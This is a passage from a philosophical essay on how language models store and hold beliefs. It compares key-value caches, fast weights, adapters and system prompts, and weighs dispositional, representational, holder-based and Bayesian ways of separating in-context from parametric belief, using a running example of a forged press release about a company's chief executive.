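The cache is not a perfect example of recoverable storage either, because the entries for later tokens keep traces of a deleted passage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, found that deleting only the passage's own entries can fail completely. Their method replaces those entries with learned ones that counteract the passage's influence, which avoids recomputing all the later entries. On the kinds of task it had trained on, the method nearly matched full recomputation. As contexts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, its running time rose by about 30 per cent, compared with a 17.6-fold rise for recomputation. After this procedure, the model behaves much as if it had never read the release, although traces of the release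 are still in the cache. Whether the release has been "removed" therefore depends on whether the word refers to the model's behaviour or to the contents of the cache.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, avoid the traces with a model that encodes each block of text separately and combines the blocks only when it generates an answer. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory the model would have had without it. In all 40 of their test settings, deleting the block that contained a planted item reduced its retrieval to the level found with a text that had never contained it. The models' perplexity ranged from 4.7 per cent lower to 2.8 per cent higher than that of transformers with the same kind of position encoding, but transformers with rotary encoding did clearly better than both. Whether deleted information can be recovered therefore depends partly on the model's design. Deletion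 affects only the memory, so if the slow weights also contained Mensah's name, it would still be there.

Weights can also hold recoverable text. The training for *SHINE* (2026), which generates adapters, includes reconstructing the full document from the adapter. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) similarly examines what an adapter contains by loading it into the base model and questioning the model with no document in the prompt.

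Trained weights alone don't determine which training examples produced them because, as Irie and colleagues point out, a matrix can be written as a lookup in more than one way. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) repeats the conclusion from the dual form that linear layers retain information about every training input and never "forget", though they may lose access to it. This is true of the complete list of inputs and error signals, but a file of weights does not include that list.

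Some methods rule out recovery from the start. The test procedure in *Cortex* (2026) gives a model one text after another and doesn't allow earlier texts to be stored or revisited. If the third of ten texts turned out to be the forged press release, Norvik would have no clean way to remove it from the weights.

### Five cases

The table applies the four criteria to five ways of storing the news about Mensah. In the table, the adapter is made from the press release alone, while in the other cases the release is part of a longer document or conversation. The last column covers only what is stored, because anyone who still has the full text could start again without the release.

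| Case | Parameter or activation? | Learned by gradient descent? | Kept after the session? | Can someone remove the release alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Activation: in-context | No: in-context | No: in-context | Yes, apart from traces in later entries: in-context |
| Gated DeltaNet state | Depends on the description | Yes: parametric | No: in-context | No: parametric |
| Feed-forward weights updated on a document, then reset | Parameter: parametric | Yes: parametric | No: in-context | No: parametric |
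| Adapter generated from a document | Parameter: parametric | No: in-context | Yes: parametric | Yes, by unloading the adapter: in-context |
| System prompt in every session | Activation: in-context | No: in-context | Yes: parametric | Yes, by editing the prompt: in-context |

An ordinary cache is in-context in every column, and ordinary trained weights would be parametric in all of them. The classification of each of the other four cases varies by column.

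The Gated DeltaNet state and the adapter are near opposites, so giving both the same label means ignoring some of their differences. A gradient rule produces the state, which mixes the press release with the rest of the conversation and disappears when the conversation ends. The adapter comes from a single pass without gradient steps, lasts as long as someone keeps the file, and can be unloaded at any time.

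How cleanly text can be removed from the updated feed-forward weights depends on how much of it one wants to remove. If the press release were the only thing the model had read, resetting the weights would remove it completely, just as unloading the adapter does. Since Doc-to-LoRA gives each chunk of a long document its own outer products, an engineer should also be able to remove a single chunk from its adapter. In this respect, a set of weights allows cleaner removal than a transformer's cache. Merging can undo this advantage. *Latent Merger* combines several documents into one fixed-size adapter, so unloading it removes all of them.

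The system prompt counts as parametric only if the line is drawn by duration, and hardly anyone would call it that. This suggests that people who talk about parametric belief mean more than that it lasts. An operator could also turn the prompt into an adapter. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, generated adapters from documents for a model with 284 billion parameters. On new documents, the model's top guess for the next token was right 84.9 per cent of the time with the adapter and 63.4 per cent without it. They suggest using the adapter alone for speed, or together with the document for accuracy. If the operator used both the adapter and the prompt, Mensah's name would be in two kinds of storage at once, and there might be no single answer to which one the belief is in.

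Gradient descent and removal are separate criteria, although their columns happen to agree in all five cases. A cache trained only on the press release comes from gradient descent, yet deleting the file removes the release and nothing else.

### Gone, a matter of degree, or several lines

The collapse argument is right that storage in weights no longer settles whether a belief is in-context. If one state can be both in-context and parametric, the terms are not opposites, but that doesn't show that the distinction between them has vanished. Behrouz and colleagues themselves call test-time training "parametric in-context learning", where "parametric" describes the form of the storage and "in-context" describes where the information came from and how long it stays. They use the same distinction to contrast it with attention, which they call non-parametric in-context learning.

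They also propose, more constructively, replacing the line with a scale of update frequency. This works well for models with several groups of weights that change at different speeds, and it avoids an arbitrary cut-off. But update frequency is a poor guide to how long a particular piece of information survives, and it doesn't show whether anyone can remove that information. Rannen-Triki and colleagues' model updated its weights equally often with and without a reset between books, but information carried over to the next book only without the reset. Attention is at the fastest end of the scale, yet it may read the same system prompt for years.

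The table fits best with the view that several lines have always separated in-context from parametric belief. Trained weights and a cache differ in every respect, so nobody working with ordinary transformers had to decide which difference made a belief parametric. Han and colleagues' survey in effect already takes this view. It puts caches, adapters and edited weights in one category, but compares kinds of memory separately by what they store, how they write it, how long it persists, and how easily someone can correct or delete it. In persistence alone, the category ranges from caches that last one session to permanent edits.

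The old agreement between the lines was not entirely a coincidence, though this view can make it look like one. A fixed-size store that takes in many texts has to combine them, which makes it harder to remove one. Gradient descent on a large set of shared weights is expensive, so companies have a reason to keep the result and use it for everyone. So the lines will probably keep agreeing in many systems, and "parametric" will remain a useful shorthand there. For the systems in the middle of the table, it is better to say which property is meant. For example, if Norvik has to retract the press release, it needs to know whether the release can be removed on its own, while a customer who asks about the company next week only needs the model to still have the news.

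## Lines drawn by who holds a belief and what work it does

Where a model stores a fact, how it learned the fact and how long it will retain it are questions about storage. Most philosophical theories of belief start instead with what a belief leads its holder to do. They also raise the question of who or what the holder is, which can't be settled by describing storage alone.

### Theories that look only at responses

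On a dispositional account, to believe that Paul Mensah leads Norvik is to be disposed to act and reason as if he did. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that neither view requires any particular internal structure. A key-value cache, a recurrent state or an adapter could therefore support the same belief, provided it led to the same responses. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline believer. This condition affects whether language models believe anything at all, but it applies equally to Adler's name in the weights and Mensah's in the context.

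Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town, Smallville, where a program writes each agent's observations and plans to a text file and passes the important ones to a language model. They think an agent's beliefs are best identified with sentences in that file. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and used their suggestions. By this standard, an agent with "Paul Mensah leads Norvik" in its file could believe it even though nothing in the language model had changed.

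Where a belief is stored can still matter indirectly, by changing the model's responses. When challenged, Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept asserting false facts that prompted models stopped asserting. A dispositionalist would call the fine-tuned models' belief firmer, but would count an equally firm prompted belief as the same kind of belief.

### Theories that require an inner state

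Representational theories ask for more, namely an internal state that stands for the fact and has the right effects. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, cover combinations of sentences, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
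- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work for every subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

The criteria describe a pattern of activity that marks a sentence as true or false and that a probe can read. A fast-weight matrix is not such a pattern, because it stores an association that has no effect until a query arrives. The criteria apply more naturally to what the matrix contributes to the model's internal vectors. A researcher could let a model read the press release, wait until the text has left the attention window, and then probe those vectors as the model processes sentences about Norvik.

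Accuracy requires the probe to rate "Mensah leads Norvik" as true. Coherence requires it to rate the negation as false, and to rate "Mensah leads Norvik and Paris is in France" as true, which combines a fact from the fast state with one from the slow weights. A failure of coherence might come from the probe rather than the model. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a test of an earlier probe, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as resetting the matrix and checking whether the model still predicts that Mensah will sign the letter to shareholders. Hu's experiment with frozen fast weights shows that a model can depend heavily on such a matrix to predict text, but it does not show that the model gets facts from the matrix.

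Uniformity is the most useful of the four here. One could train the probe only on facts from pretraining and test it on facts the model has just read. If the probe worked, the model would represent both as true in the same way. If it failed, that would be some evidence of a line between the two inside the model. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that training can move any such line, because their trained model showed fewer internal signs of treating a false claim in its prompt as false.

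For some philosophers, whether a state counts as a belief also depends on where its function comes from. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, note that a dictionary carries information without believing it. They say a false belief is defective, whereas a state that only helps to model text is defective only if it models the text badly. They argue that pretraining alone gives a model no beliefs in this sense, but that fine-tuning can produce them if it rewards truthful answers.

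The contents of fast weights could plausibly inherit a standard of truth if fine-tuning for truthfulness has shaped the slow weights that write and read them. The inner loop doesn't supply that standard, since a memory that stores a forged press release perfectly meets its objective in full, and nobody rewarded that particular matrix for being true. Human memory is similar, because evolution selected its mechanisms and not the particular memory a person formed this morning.

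In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein place a model's representations in its activations, which they describe as temporary. They contrast activations with the more permanent weights, which encode what the model has learned. A fast-weight matrix doesn't fit either description well, because it is temporary but also encodes something learned.

### Stored and active beliefs

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call an inactive but available belief like this dispositional, and an active one occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

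The distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief differs from the one between in-context and parametric belief, even in an ordinary transformer. If a user pastes in the press release and then asks for a soup recipe, Mensah's name stays in the cache, where it has little or no effect until someone asks about Norvik. That makes the belief dispositional, though it isn't in the weights. In a new conversation, a model that is about to answer "Adler" has an occurrent belief that came from its weights. Fast weights make the mismatch more obvious, because a programmer would call the matrix an activation, yet its contents can go unused for thousands of tokens. Chalmers's definitions still hold, but the mapping onto activations and weights needs to change.

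Another objection is that the definition of dispositional belief ignores how much computation a model needs to express the belief. A model that can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by writing out the steps will arrive at 7,006,652. It seems wrong to say that it believed this all along, and if it did, it also has beliefs about countless other products. Stored facts also differ in how much computation they take to retrieve. A transformer can find Mensah's name in its cache with a few attention lookups. An agent that has the name in a text file must search the file and read the result. A model that learned only "The chief executive of Norvik is Paul Mensah" might have to go through a list of companies before it could say which one he runs.

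One repair is to count as beliefs only what a model can produce in a single forward pass. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a deeper model can do more in one pass, but it excludes most long multiplications. It doesn't separate in-context from parametric belief, though, because the model can produce both Adler's name, which is in the weights, and Mensah's, which is in the cache, in one pass.

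### Model, instance or persona

A model that has never seen the press release is disposed to answer "Mensah" if someone shows it the release. If this disposition were enough for belief, the model would believe almost anything a user might tell it. A dispositionalist therefore has to specify whose dispositions count and in which circumstances.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates for what holds a belief. One candidate is the model, the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. They report that David Chalmers rejects it because it is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Lederman, who approach the question as interpretationists, agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour across all its uses. Another candidate is the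 hardware, but one conversation may run on several servers, and one chip may process many conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation takes place.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to "conversation-based memory threads", which can continue even if the service switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model cannot use the old one's cache and has to build its own from the transcript. On their view, if the old model had learned of Mensah's appointment, the new one forms its own belief with the same content.

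They also cite the cache to argue against Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 cached signals, one for each key-value head, layer and earlier position. The argument also applies to fast weights, which likewise work only with the slow weights that wrote them. It may be stronger there, because if the operator has deleted the text, the fast-weight matrix can be the only link to it, and switching models would lose whatever was stored only in that matrix.

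The instance view suggests a simple line. A parametric belief would belong to the model, so every instance would start with it, and an in-context belief would belong to a single instance.

Personas complicate the question of who holds a belief. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable character that a model can adopt repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant. They defend two further candidates for the holder: the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the set of mechanisms that produces a given persona wherever it appears. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and shifted the cached keys and values for its own earlier words by about 15 per cent towards the assistant persona. They then asked each version who it was ten times. The original called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time,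 while the edited version called itself a language model every time. They also cite evidence that the active persona can affect which claims a model internally represents as true.

If so, some beliefs might be in the slow weights yet appear only when a certain persona is active, so they would belong to neither the whole model nor one instance. Beliefs about facts like who Norvik's chief executive is are probably less affected. When the persona changes mid-conversation, the new one can still draw on the whole cache, including the press release. Beckmann and Butlin accept this as a drawback of treating the new persona as a new mind.

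### Beliefs that instances share and beliefs they don't

Smolin and Wilder's method makes part of this dispute measurable. For each model, they asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They assumed that one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumption is

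$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each question has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which stay the same across cases. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 2.77$, a model would recommend a test half the time if it gave the patient a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease, and 94 per cent of the time if it gave a 50 per cent chance. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The method does not depend on where a belief is stored, so researchers could apply it unchanged to a model with fast weights after the text has left the context.

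To compare instances, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times without asking for a number. They then continued each stretch of reasoning several times and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers for each of 30 cases per area. About half the variation within a case was between stretches of reasoning. Answers from one stretch could usually still be predicted to some extent from answers from another, but less well than from other answers in the same stretch.

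So instances of one model have much in common but also develop beliefs of their own. The figure of one half is a share of the variation within a case, which may be small, so it doesn't show that the instances disagree by much. Still, no branch had received new information about the patient or the game. An instance can acquire a belief that other instances lack just by following a different line of reasoning, and such a belief comes neither from training nor from anything a user supplied.

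### One session's memory, loaded for everyone

Suppose Norvik's assistant has a fast-weight memory and reads the press release in a single session on Monday. That night the operator saves the matrix and makes it the starting state for every user. The numbers in the matrix don't change, so it returns the same output for every query. But by Tuesday every instance can name Mensah, when only one could on Monday. If a parametric belief is a belief that belongs to the model, then copying the matrix has turned an in-context belief into a parametric one.

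The operator could also have loaded the matrix gradually, first for one colleague, then for a department, then for half the users. It is hard to say at which step the model, rather than only some of its instances, acquired the belief.

One could respond that a model with a new starting matrix is a new model, so the old one never acquired the belief. This response requires deciding whether the starting state is one of the model's weights, which raises the question of storage again. On Chalmers's thread view, if taking over the context of an earlier conversation is enough to continue its thread, every user on Tuesday may be talking to a continuation of Monday's interlocutor.

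Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a similar, well-known case about a person in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook. They argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, as someone with an ordinary memory would have. They think the notebook can hold his belief even though it is outside his head, because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it without question.

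The saved matrix does well by these standards. The program loads it automatically, and later layers use its output regardless of its source. A note in the prompt may do worse, because a model can treat it as somebody's assertion. Clark and Chalmers also consider, with less confidence, whether Otto must have endorsed the information in the past for it to count as his belief. Tuesday's instances would fail that test, since none of them assessed the press release.

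If a thousand people each relied on a photocopy of Otto's notebook as he relies on the original, there would be a thousand believers, not one large one. Similarly, the saved matrix gives the same belief to many instances, and "the model believes it" is shorthand for that. The analogy is imperfect because all the instances read the matrix with the same slow weights, while the thousand people have different minds. This difference is a reasonable argument for regarding the model as the real believer.

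The holder line has practical consequences even if it depends on how people deploy a matrix rather than on what the matrix contains. On Monday, two instances that both answered "Mensah" had each read something that said so. On Tuesday, a thousand matching answers may all come from one reading of one document, and if that document was forged, all of them are wrong.

### Prior and evidence

The remaining proposal is to draw the line by what each part contributes to an answer. Slow weights determine how a model reads evidence, and the fast state records what the evidence was. Bayesian statistics has the same division between a prior and data. Let $h$ be the claim that Mensah leads Norvik and $e$ the arrival of the press release. Then

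$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(h)\,P(e \mid h) + P(\text{not } h)\,P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that, after training, the model assigns $h$ a probability of 0.1 and expects such a release to appear with probability 0.9 if $h is true and 0.01 if it is false. Reading the release raises the probability of $h$ to 0.91. If training had taught the model that forgeries are common, so that it expected the release with probability 0.3 even if $h$ were false, reading it would raise the probability of $h$ only to 0.25. The slow weights supply the prior and both likelihoods, and the fast state needs to record only that the release arrived.

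This criterion works well for designs that are hard to classify by storage. A cache, a Gated DeltaNet state and a feed-forward layer that changes during reading all record what the model has read, so what they add is in-context, whether or not gradient descent is involved. The criterion also helps with a gap in Herrmann and Levinstein's account. They think it may be reasonable to expect a model's beliefs to change coherently while it reads, with the Bayesian rule as the standard example, but they hesitate to expect this when training changes the weights. A model like TTT-E2E fits both cases, because it changes its weights in response to what it is reading. The role criterion groups these updates with reading, so one could fairly ask whether they respond sensibly to evidence.

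But the division depends on the starting point. An ideal observer who begins with no preference and sees 20 heads in 40 tosses expects another head with probability 21/42. An observer who had seen no tosses but started with those two numbers as a prior would make the same prediction and revise it in the same way. Nothing in the numbers distinguishes recorded evidence from a prior. When Norvik's operator saves the matrix, the evidence stored in it on Monday serves as the prior on Tuesday.

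A more serious objection is that the context can also change how a model reads later text. A user might paste in a warning that somebody is forging Norvik's press releases, and then the release itself. The warning is something the model has read, but it also does the work of a prior. The instruction to rely on trained knowledge in Jeripity Venkata's tests had a similar effect. The slow weights, for their part, hold facts as well as ways of reading:

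| | In the slow weights | In the context or fast state |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Ruth Adler leads Norvik | Paul Mensah leads Norvik |
| A way of reading | Company press releases are usually genuine | Somebody is forging Norvik's press releases |

Some fast-weight models go further, and their input changes the update rule itself. *Nested Learning*, for example, presents a model that learns its own update algorithm. Suppose the warning lowers a delta-rule memory's write strength for later press releases from 0.9 to 0.1. If the memory returned 0 for a key and a release pairs that key with the value 1, the memory will return 0.1 after the write instead of 0.9. Part of how the model processes evidence is then stored in its fast state.

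A defender can reply that training still determines how the model responds to the warning. In Bayesian terms, a complete prior already includes the probability of the release given the warning, so the warning is just more evidence. Similarly, a self-modifying memory starts with a rule from training and changes it in ways the rule allows.

The reply works for every case, but only because it no longer depends on what a state does. Whatever training fixed counts as prior, including Adler's name, and whatever the model computed from its input counts as evidence, including a new update rule. The line is clear, but it depends on when the numbers last changed. It also groups together the fact and the way of reading in the table's last column, although Norvik would need to treat them differently. Removing the press release takes away one fact, while removing the warning changes how the model reads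 every later press release.
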